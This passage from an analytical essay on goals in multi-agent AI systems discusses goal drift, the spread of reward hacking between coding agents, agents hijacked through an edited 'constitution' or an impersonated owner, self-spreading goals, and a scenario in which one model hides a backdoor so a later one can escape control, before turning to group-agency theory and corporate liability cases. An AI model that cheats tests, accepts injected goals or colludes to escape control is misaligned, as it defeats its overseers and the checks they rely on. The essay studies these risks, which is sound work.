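Another of their experiments comes close to a swap test for prompts. After 15 steps of profit-seeking, the researchers rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) to ask for low emissions, but left the transcript unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit, so the transcript influenced them more than the prompt did. An old goal can also continue to have effects after every text that mentions it is gone. In a further trading experiment, several models that took over from GPT-4o mini invested new money correctly but kept the shares it had bought for an earlier goal. A new purchasing model could inherit a year-long contract with Brandt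 in the same way.

Whether a model keeps following a written instruction also depends on what training has put into its weights. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing instruction in a project file, followed by 12 programming requests. Comments in the shared code argued against the instruction. When the file required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed and the comments urged security, the agent was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth request. When the file required security and the comments urged speed, it largely obeyed. Grok Code Fast 1 differed on privacy, where comments about usefulness led it to stop anonymising user data. The effect of the same instruction therefore depended on the model, which is an interaction in the sense of the swap test. Purchasing workers might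 stop following a prompt to skip a fraud check sooner than a prompt to carry it out.

A system can drift while still holding its original goal. Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, interprets many such failures as weakness of will, in which a model "knows" the right answer but gives in to a local temptation. He tested only simple factual questions, so the idea applies to goals only by analogy, but it fits the trading models that named the right goal and didn't follow it. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, use "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal crowds out the overall task. In a team, this can happen when a verifier keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough. At the bicycle maker, a reviewer could block so many orders that the workshop ran out of spokes, even though nobody had changed the prompts or notes.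 Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to watch for drift and intervene, which raised a five-role team's score by 5.34 points. Without the training, the same kind of supervision made the team perform worse.

### Shared files and long-term memory

The agents in these experiments mostly worked from one continuous transcript. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes a two-week study of six agents with email accounts, unrestricted command-line access and files that lasted between sessions. Twenty researchers interacted with them freely, some helpfully and some as attackers. One user persuaded one agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" and keep it in an online document, and later added instructions about "holidays" to it. Ash then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the chat server and shared the altered document with other agents. Sharing documents in this way might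 also spread a goal among instances running at the same time.

The user had altered a stored text, and Ash's behaviour changed with it. In other trials the same agent refused more than 14 attempts to slip instructions into its input, including disguised code and fake marks of authority. Ash may have trusted the constitution because it had helped to write it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had put into his notebook, and leave the question open. The added text steered Ash's actions either way, but the answer would affect whether the new aim was Ash's own or an outsider's.

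Another attacker changed his display name to match Ash's owner's and opened a new channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the false identity, renamed itself, overwrote its workspace files and gave him administrator access. A single conversation can therefore erase goals stored in files. Memory can also have large effects without containing a goal. One agent's email server stopped working after large attachments and growing memory files filled its storage.

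Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that developers will give agents more memory because it is profitable. A person who can't form new memories is hard to employ in knowledge work, and an agent that remembers how it solved a problem is worth more than one that has to start again. But agents with memory also accumulate new beliefs and habits, so how well their behaviour matches what people want may change after release. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that starts out well behaved, or schemes only occasionally, might come to behave like a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. The drift experiments make this more plausible, but none of them followed agents that wrote their own notes for months. If this happened to the bicycle maker's assistant and the goal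 was in its notes, replacing the model would not remove the goal. Erasing the notes would remove it, at least until the model wrote it down again, but the firm would also lose everything useful that the assistant had learned about its suppliers.

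## How one instance's aim spreads to others

Suppose the bicycle maker now runs ten purchasing workers at the same time, and in one week all ten start splitting large orders. They may do this because they run on the same weights, because they all encountered the same trigger, or because one worker started and its messages led the others to do the same. Only in the last case has the behaviour spread from one instance to another, and cutting the link between the workers early enough would have stopped it. The firm needs another model if the weights are the cause, and it needs to remove the trigger if that is the cause.

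### Why instances act alike

Instances of one model often make the same choice even with a huge range of options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a writers' workshop in which Claude agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in different runs couldn't read each other's stories, so the title presumably came from their shared weights and prompt.

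A trigger is something in the environment that changes the behaviour of every instance that encounters it. If a supplier's website announced that orders under 5,000 euros ship the same day, all ten workers might start splitting orders. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, calls this "environment-agent spread" and distinguishes it from "agent-agent spread", in which ideas or behaviours pass between agents. But each worker that read the announcement would have changed even without the other nine, so nothing passed between them.

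Saying that a behaviour spread is a causal claim. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines contagion among people as the effect of one person's earlier outcome on a contact's later one. She describes two pairs of friends at an imaginary college whose weight gain an observer might mistake for one friend influencing the other. Pat and Lee become friends because injuries have stopped both of them running, and then Pat gains weight, followed by Lee. Cam and Sam gain weight one after the other because fast-food restaurants have replaced their neighbourhood's grocery shop and gym. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that observation can't generally separate influence from prior similarity without strong assumptions. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in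 *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, see a similar problem with the OpenAI agents that converged on one message board in July 2026, since common inputs, independent discovery and a hidden channel could all explain the convergence.

Nobody can rerun Lee's year without Pat, but a firm can run the same worker twice and change one message. For workers A and B:

spread effect = P(B splits orders | B sees A's split orders) − P(B splits orders | B sees A's ordinary orders)

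The weights, the prompt and the surroundings are the same on both sides of the comparison. If all the workers split orders but this difference is zero, the cause is in the weights or the surroundings. The firm can tell which by hiding the supplier's announcement or trying another model.

### Cooperation without a deal

Instances with similar motives can work together even if none of them influences another. Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6 has a chance to hide a backdoor in some code, which GPT-8 could later use to escape human control. The two can't bargain because GPT-8 doesn't exist yet. But if GPT-6 cares about some outcome, and expects GPT-8 to care about it too because their designs and training data are so similar, it has a reason to help. Even if their values don't match exactly, Carlsmith expects GPT-6's to be much closer to GPT-8's than to a given human's, which could be enough to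 make GPT-6 prefer that AIs gain power. He finds this one of the more worrying variants of scheming, though he says different training could make AIs' motives diverge a great deal.

The argument looks stronger for ten instances of one model than for two generations of models, but it still depends on what the instances want. If ten workers all want the manager removed, each can help bring that about from the start, without exchanging messages. Ten reward-seekers are just as alike, but they may report one another instead.

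### How cheating spread among coding agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking spreads between agents, using 17 experiments with preregistered designs and predictions. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

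Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheating solutions appeared as accepted and honest ones as rejected.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and no teammate could have influenced them. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record when he removed it from their instructions. The sentence triggered cheating in each agent separately, but a researcher who only counted cheats in teams might have thought the cheating had spread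 from one agent to another.

In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These teams had produced their own records, so the teammate and the agent could both have cheated because the problem made cheating tempting. Vaid therefore also set the number of accepted cheats in the record himself.

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
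|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The spread effect is the difference between the first two columns. For gpt-5.6-luna it is 52 points, and the starting rate matches that of single agents that had read the trigger sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

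A teammate's cheat could influence an agent by showing it how to pass the test or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence of both. When he showed single agents a working cheat with no author or label, cheating rose only from 4 to 12 of 60 agents. Agents were far more likely to copy the same cheat when the record labelled it accepted than when the record labelled it rejected or left it unlabelled. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Cheats still spread after being rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

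The effect could also persist without the record. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Much as in the experiments on goal drift, the full transcript influenced agents strongly, but a short summary passed on little of that influence. A purchasing worker's bad habit might therefore fade overnight unless a person or process wrote it into the notes file in a form that later workers would act on.

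Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The agents hadn't chosen their neighbours, so the gap can't be explained by similar agents choosing each other. In separate teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. The cheating didn't carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

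Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so if the cheat had already been accepted in the record. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results give little evidence of how often such a chain would begin in ordinary use.

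Which models resist taking on another model's aim seems to depend on the setting. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated, then gave the resulting code to other models as examples. Given ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated about 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 almost never did. On hard tasks, some chains of agents kept cheating after the original cheater had left, and in one chain the agents added increasingly persuasive justifications to the code. Agents may also continue a course of action that they would rarely start. Wu and colleagues gave agents a harmful task that another model had apparently half finished. The agents did harm in 40 to 95 per cent of these cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. They also did harm more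 often than when someone asked them directly for the same harm.

### Passing on a goal unrelated to the task

A cheat helps an agent with its existing work, but agents might also adopt and pass on goals unrelated to that work. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses*. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve messages promoting causes such as whale welfare or AI supremacy. One agent in a team of six coding agents received such a message in its system prompt and could contact the others only by direct message. Another agent counted as affected if its own memory file clearly advocated the cause. In a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, agents adopted the whale welfare cause, wrote code for translating whale calls and recorded the project in their memories. Agents running on the same model resisted AI supremacy, but that cause spread among agents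 running on Gemini 3 Flash. Harmful causes generally spread less well than harmless ones.

The researchers also arranged agents in a chain, where each pair met briefly before losing its context, so that a goal could survive only in files. If an affected agent passes the goal on with probability p each time it meets a new agent, and meets n of them, the goal tends to spread when

n × p > 1

For one set of messages that told agents to take some action, p was 55 per cent when the host wrote the message into a file that the scaffold loads into its system prompt, and 17 per cent when the host stored it elsewhere. The content often changed as it spread. In one chain, a message about American dominance became a concern for the Linux servers the agents ran on, and it kept spreading in that form.

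Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, even to new messages the researchers developed to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded affected ones to clean up their files. The messages mostly failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the messages. Anderson agrees that this kind of spread is currently easy to prevent, but suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

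Vaid's results support that caution. A warning is effective against a stranger's request to serve a new cause, which an agent can recognise as foreign to its task, but less effective against a shortcut the system itself has just accepted. More instructions don't always help. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents became more antisocial while playing games against each other, and repeating their system prompts often made this worse.

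### Influence that nobody can read in the messages

Filters and warnings rely on someone recognising the harmful content. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a case where it is invisible. For a small Qwen model, a preference for the number 613 happens to make the answer "lion" more likely when someone asks for its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and to share that love, and each agent then talked only to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal linked to the number.

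Talking about any number could change the answers, so Weckbecker and colleagues compared the chosen numbers with random ones. In the first agent, the chosen numbers made "lion" about 20 times as likely, on average, as random numbers did. In the sixth, they made it about twice as likely. By the end of the chain, the effect was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals tested. A test of truthfulness with three agents compared numbers picked to encourage true answers with numbers picked to encourage false ones. Truthfulness differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third.

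These effects are small, but Anderson notes that such influence would be much harder to filter or monitor. The influence spreads through messages but also depends on shared weights, because a message changes only a model that links that number with that animal. It would probably not spread through a chain of agents built on different models.

### What an affected instance acquires

A higher chance of answering "lion" is hardly a motive, because it doesn't show that an agent would work towards any outcome. The other experiments provide better evidence of a motive. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying a teammate's, so each had to find its own way to pass the faulty test. The agents in the whale experiment wrote the cause into their memories and started projects to serve it. In both cases, the affected instance pursued a goal it probably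 would not have pursued without the other agent's influence.

When an aim spreads, each affected instance therefore gains a component motive. If one worker persuades the other nine to keep orders away from the manager, the assistant has a system-level goal and ten instances with a matching motive. The firm could find that motive by testing any one of them with the messages still in its context. Such a goal can be hard to remove, but individual instances do hold it. If the message that spread were only "small orders arrive sooner", a test of each worker would instead find only a wish for prompt delivery.

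## When a group has judgements and goals of its own

If every worker wants only prompt delivery, can the purchasing assistant as a whole still aim to keep the manager out of the way? Philosophers have long debated whether courts, committees and companies can likewise have goals that their members don't share. Much of the modern debate starts from a puzzle about voting. The puzzle concerns judgements, meaning yes-or-no answers to questions, so extending it to goals takes further argument.

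### Three reviewers and one release

Suppose the bicycle maker also sells an app for its electric bikes, and three reviewer instances decide whether to ship each update. The firm's rule is to ship an update if the tests pass and no user is harmed, and otherwise hold it back. Reviewer A thinks the latest update meets both requirements. B agrees about the tests but thinks a change to the motor settings could hurt someone. C sees no danger but thinks a test failed.

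| | Tests pass? | No user is harmed? | Ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer applies the rule correctly. If the scaffold counts the votes in the last column, the firm holds the update back by two votes to one. If it counts the votes on each requirement and then applies the rule, the firm ships the update. If it records all three majorities as the team's judgements, those judgements are inconsistent under the rule.

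The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in contract cases decided by several judges, where a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that discusses connected questions and has to answer them together.

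Reviewer A at least agrees with shipping the update, but a group can also reach a decision that all its members oppose. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so the company would make the sacrifice if it voted on the conditions separately.

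### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit consider any procedure that turns members' judgements on connected propositions into group judgements, and they ask it to meet three conditions. Universal domain means that the procedure works for every combination of views, as long as each member's views are rational. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who holds which view. Systematicity means that the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

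For List and Pettit, a set of judgements is rational if it is complete (it contains each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains whatever follows from the propositions in it). They proved that no procedure meeting their three conditions on procedures always gives the group a rational set, even when every member has one.

With three reviewers the reasoning is short. Let P stand for "the tests pass" and Q for "no user is harmed". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so propositions with equal support get the same answer. In the table above,

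P has 2 supporters (A and B)

Q has 2 supporters (A and C)

not-(P and Q) has 2 supporters (B and C)

The team must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it rejects not-(P and Q), so completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has rejected. In a team with an even number of reviewers, a tie over "P and Q" is enough to cause a problem, since the proposition and its negation then have equal support.

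### What a consistent group gives up

List and Pettit infer that a group must either be less responsive to its members or accept judgements that are less than fully rational. They describe four workable ways to handle this trade-off, and a scaffold could use any of them.

One way out is to drop anonymity and let the orchestrator decide, so that the team's judgements are the orchestrator's. Another is to give up universal domain and hope that discussion brings the members' views into line. List found that this works if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of the opponents. Majority voting then returns exactly the judgements of the member in the middle. Instances of one model may well meet this condition more easily than people do, but the firm can't count on it.

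The team could also give up completeness and act only on large majorities. Consistency is safe if the required share is

more than (k − 1) / k

where k is the number of propositions, counting each together with its negation. The app case has three, so a judgement needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three reviewers. They agree unanimously on nothing in the table, and the team would be stuck. Finally, the team could give up systematicity by voting on the requirements and deriving the decision from the results.

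These remedies differ in whether they can give a group views of its own. When the orchestrator decides, or when the views line up, the group's judgements all match those of a single member. When the rule is unanimity, every member shares them. Only voting on the requirements can commit a group to something that all its members reject, and this takes at least three requirements. With two, the majorities must share at least one reviewer, who will agree with shipping. The theorem shows that a group open to every combination of views can't always follow its majority on every question and stay rational, but not that any group must hold a view that none of its members holds. Whether a group can hold such a view depends on its procedure, which in a composite AI system can often be read in the scaffold's code.

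Sometimes, though, nobody chose the procedure. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September, when it must decide whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes are on record and limit what it can consistently say. A notes file can have the same effect. Monday's reviewers record that the tests pass, and Tuesday's, with different contexts, record that no user is harmed. On Wednesday an instance reads both entries, applies the firm's rule and ships the update, although most of the earlier reviewers would have held it back. Here one instance does believe the update should ship, but it got that belief from the record.

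### From judgements to an agent

A group can have consistent judgements without being an agent. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* explains that, in Pettit's account, certain groups face overwhelming pressure to keep their collective views rational, even if many or all members reject some of those views. A political party, for example, can't govern by contradictory policies. The purchasing assistant could face similar pressure from the firm, which would soon repair a scaffold that kept placing and cancelling the same order.

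In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List sets out conditions for agency that build on his work with Pettit. An agent has beliefs, which are states that represent how things are, and desires or goals, which are states that encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A group agent is a group that meets these conditions as a whole. The purchasing assistant plausibly has beliefs, in its notes and supplier data, and it certainly acts, but it is much less obvious which of its states would encode a wish to avoid the manager.

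List uses social science to argue that some groups really are agents. Economists model firms, and scholars of international relations model states, as agents with goals of their own. In his view, if researchers can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, they have provisional grounds for thinking that it has the property. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians on a street, or even to workers on strike, who act together but remain the only agents involved. A group can be an agent even if its members fight over its aims, as long as observers still need the group's goals to explain what it does.

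He then suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people and their procedures in place of electronic hardware. The comparison matters to him mainly because both can do harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. It fits composite systems unusually well because they are electronic and organised like a group. List concedes that he has no impossibility theorem to separate an AI system from its human designers. He says he doesn't need one, because designers only cause the system to exist, whereas members make up a group. But the purchasing assistant is made up of instances, so List and Pettit's theorem applies to them directly. The assistant's judgements also depend on its scaffold and notes, which do not count as voters in the theorem.

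### Plans inside the members, predictions from outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system, with no further test. Taking this stance means assuming that something has beliefs and goals and working out what it would sensibly do next. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from physical laws or from knowledge of how it was designed to work. List objects that successfully explaining or predicting something as an agent is evidence of agency, but not the same thing as agency.

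Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, explains group intentions through the intentions of the members. Suppose two workers are restocking the workshop together. On his account, they share the intention to restock it if each intends that the two of them restock it, and each intends that this happen because of both their intentions and through plans that mesh, meaning plans they can carry out together. All this must also be common knowledge between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that the plans needn't mesh at the start. One worker may favour Brandt and the other a cheaper supplier, provided that both intend to settle on something compatible. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that individuals' ability to plan their own activities over time, with a few additions, is enough to explain how people act together on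 a small scale.

By this standard, ten workers who plan with one another to keep orders from the manager share an intention, and each has a matching motive, but ten who want prompt delivery share at most an intention to deliver promptly. They could still have another kind of group goal, because Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Salomone-Sehr (2023) holds that a common plan that coordinates the activity is enough, even without a shared intention. This view would fit a team in which only the orchestrator has read the whole plan.

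By Dennett's test, the assistant could have a goal that none of its workers has, but it doesn't automatically have one. So far, a wish for prompt delivery predicts the split orders as well as a wish to avoid the manager does. If the assistant stopped splitting orders once large ones arrived as fast as small ones, there would be no extra group goal to explain.

### Members, rules and nothing else

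Individualists think that even a group's official decisions require no agent beyond its members. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, argues that when a group does something, each member contributes in the relevant way to one event and nobody else does. If four people lift a piano together, there is one lifting and there are four agents. Johannes Himmelreich had argued against this view with the example of a court in which no judge thinks the defendant guilty, yet the votes on three separate conditions produce a conviction, which leaves it unclear who convicts.

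Ludwig answers that "finds guilty" can mean either a judge's own opinion of the evidence or an official act that no judge could carry out alone. The judges agreed to the procedure, and each intends from the outset that they will convict if every condition gets a majority. So each judge intends the official conviction, even while privately thinking the evidence too weak. On this reading, the discursive dilemma shows a difference between the judges' individual opinions and the official act they perform together, and explaining it doesn't require an additional mind.

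The reply works well for judges, who know and accept the rules of their court. But a reviewer instance may only have answered two questions in its prompt, without knowing that anyone would count the answers, and then it has no intention about the release. Bratman raises a similar difficulty about human officials in his review of Ludwig's book, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, such as a judge who does her part only to be paid. He suggests that she can still belong to the institution if she is responding to incentives that others set up, as they expect and intend. For the app, those others would be the engineers who wrote the counting rule, and their intention plus the reviewers' answers does seem to account for the odd release.

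The split orders are harder to reduce in this way, because no engineer intended them. An individualist can still say that the manager's exclusion is a side effect that no person or system intends. That seems right unless the assistant keeps excluding the manager when doing so no longer saves time.

Ludwig's second argument, as Bratman's review sets it out, is that an agent needs a whole web of connected attitudes to have any intentions, and the mind of a committee "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". On this view, talk of what the committee wants is only a manner of speaking. Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) gives a similarly deflationary account of companies. List and Pettit accept that agents need such a web but think that some groups acquire one by working through discursive dilemmas. Bratman wonders whether the requirement holds only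 for individual people. If so, an institution could be an agent with a much thinner set of attitudes. Ludwig's argument has less force against an assistant with five months of connected notes on suppliers, prices and deadlines than against a committee that meets twice a year.

Ludwig's analysis of committees can't rule out that a composite AI system is a single agent. He discusses a thought experiment by Ned Block in which the citizens of China, by passing signals, reproduce the organisation of a human mind and control a body. Ludwig grants that if functionalism is true, meaning that a mind needs only the right causal organisation, the whole is an agent in its own right. What it does is then no more a matter of what the citizens do than a person's actions are a matter of what their molecules do.

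### An odd vote and a persistent aim

Suppose the app store rejects the bicycle maker's update. The three reviewers have voted, the scaffold has acted on the result, and nothing further happens. The team reached a verdict that most of its members opposed, but it isn't pursuing a goal. Anyone who knows the counting rule can predict the team's verdicts without assuming it has one.

A small change brings the system closer to having a goal of its own. Suppose the scaffold has a list of ways to distribute an update and tries the next whenever one fails. Before trying each method, it asks the reviewers separately whether the method is technically sound, safe and legal, and goes ahead if each question gets two yes votes. Each reviewer might object to every method, on different grounds, and the system would still try the store, then a direct download, then an email to customers. Someone who assumed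 that the system aimed to ship the update would predict this correctly, while someone who had only polled the reviewers would expect no release, although the reviewers only want to answer accurately.

This is about as close as the voting puzzle gets to a system-level goal with no matching motive. An obvious objection is that an engineer wrote the loop that keeps trying, so the persistence comes from the engineer's aim, and reading the code predicts the behaviour as well as ascribing a goal does. Ascribing a goal would add something to reading the code if the system also got round obstacles that nobody had listed, and a causal definition of a group agent could make the comparison between the two approaches exact. The discursive dilemma shows how a group's verdicts can differ from its members' opinions, but it doesn't explain persistence.

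### Agents made of agents in alignment research

Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), tries to bring these ideas into AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He uses Dennett's stance to identify systems where it is useful to treat both the whole (the superagent) and its parts (the subagents) as agents. He wants a mathematical theory of these systems comparable to game theory, which formalized scattered practical knowledge about conflict and cooperation. The theory should be able to describe a conflict between levels, or a whole that gains agency while its parts lose it, and it should represent both levels with the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails this last requirement because a contract isn't an agent, and the app team's vote would fail it too.

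One reader replied to Kulveit with a small model in which a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and preferences makes it the single best option. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. Each may have a good reason to flip, such as a belief that the other would otherwise match their choice. But if both flip, the pair gets each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, and however the pair ranks those results, picking the top one would be at least as good. The pair therefore shows no intent even though both players do, so agency in the parts doesn't guarantee agency in the whole.

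Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a theory that applies at every scale, from the parts of a mind to countries. He thinks the standard way of merging agents is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they merge into one agent that maximises

w × Alice's cake + (1 − w) × Bob's cake

If w is above one half, Alice gets everything, and if it is below, Bob does. At exactly one half, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so no weight makes it prefer a fair split. Alice and Bob would do better to agree on a procedure, such as letting one cut and the other choose, but Ngo accepts that a procedure like this may have no beliefs or goals of its own.

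This work is at an early stage. *Aligning what?*, a survey of research agendas in AI safety, places Ngo and Kulveit in the same agenda, which it estimates occupies the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers. Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, finds that no basic theory yet predicts when a collection of components will become one agent with its own goals. Ngo tentatively proposes that bargaining among subagents would often lead to a richer arrangement, with a prediction market to form beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values. The whole could then have goals, set by its votes. The app reviewers vote, but they have no market or auction to turn the result into a plan.

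## Corporate wrongdoing without a culpable employee

Courts have long had to decide what companies know and intend, although philosophers still disagree about when a group is an agent. A company resembles the purchasing assistant in that its staff come and go, its files outlast them, and its procedures pass work from one desk to the next. When a company causes serious harm, investigators work out in detail who did what. In some cases, many employees contributed, but prosecutors couldn't show that any one of them had committed the crime.

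### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, found that several people could have prevented it. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun saw that they were open but didn't think closing them was part of his duties. The chief officer was supposed to make sure someone closed them, but he left the car deck before anyone had. Company orders also called for officers to be on the bridge before sailing, which made it hard for him to stay and watch. The captain, David Lewry, couldn't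 see the doors from the bridge and assumed the ship was ready unless someone told him otherwise.

Sheen also blamed the company's managers ashore, writing that from top to bottom the company "was infected with the disease of sloppiness". Its ships had sailed with open doors before, and captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Some managers treated the request as a joke. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted such lights to its other ships of the same class.

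Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, rejected the company's argument that only a human being could commit manslaughter. But the trial collapsed in 1990 after 27 days, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The charges required prosecutors to prove an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," Turner said. He told the jury there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun. Lewry's lawyer said the same procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

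Under the old law, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a "directing mind" was guilty too, meaning a senior individual who could be said to embody the company (*Explanatory Notes, Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, 2007). Turner also refused to let the prosecution add together the lesser failings of several people.

Sheen still found serious negligence by the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun. The trial established only that the prosecution couldn't prove manslaughter against any of the accused. Instances in the purchasing assistant could likewise be negligent without intending to evade the manager. Suppose one worker noticed that the manager no longer received any orders to sign and didn't mention it, and the reviewer never looked at the day's total for each supplier. Each would have done its job slightly badly. If the firm tested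 each instance only for a serious intention to evade the manager, it would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that every instance was working as it should.

### Adding up what employees know

One way to convict a company without a guilty individual is to combine what its employees know. American courts did this in a case that resembles the split orders at the bicycle maker. US banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than that by handing a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until a grand jury had demanded its records. The customer and two head tellers were tried with the bank and acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

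The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew in their jobs:

A knows one part of the rule, B a second and C a third → the bank knows all three parts

In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Bownes (1987) upheld this instruction on appeal. He reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't be able to plead innocence on the grounds that no single person understood all of it.

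The crime also required the bank to have broken the law wilfully, and the jury couldn't establish that by adding up what employees knew. It had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". Jurors could judge indifference by how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and carried out its policies. The combined knowledge thus gave the bank something like a belief, but its bad intention had to come from an employee or from how the bank operated.

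The case is also weak evidence that a company can know something that none of its employees knows. A teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because the man was "a good customer". In May 1983, the bank had sent all head tellers a memo about similar transactions. Although the jury acquitted the head teller of helping to commit the crime, Bownes cited the teller's testimony as evidence of the bank's own intent.

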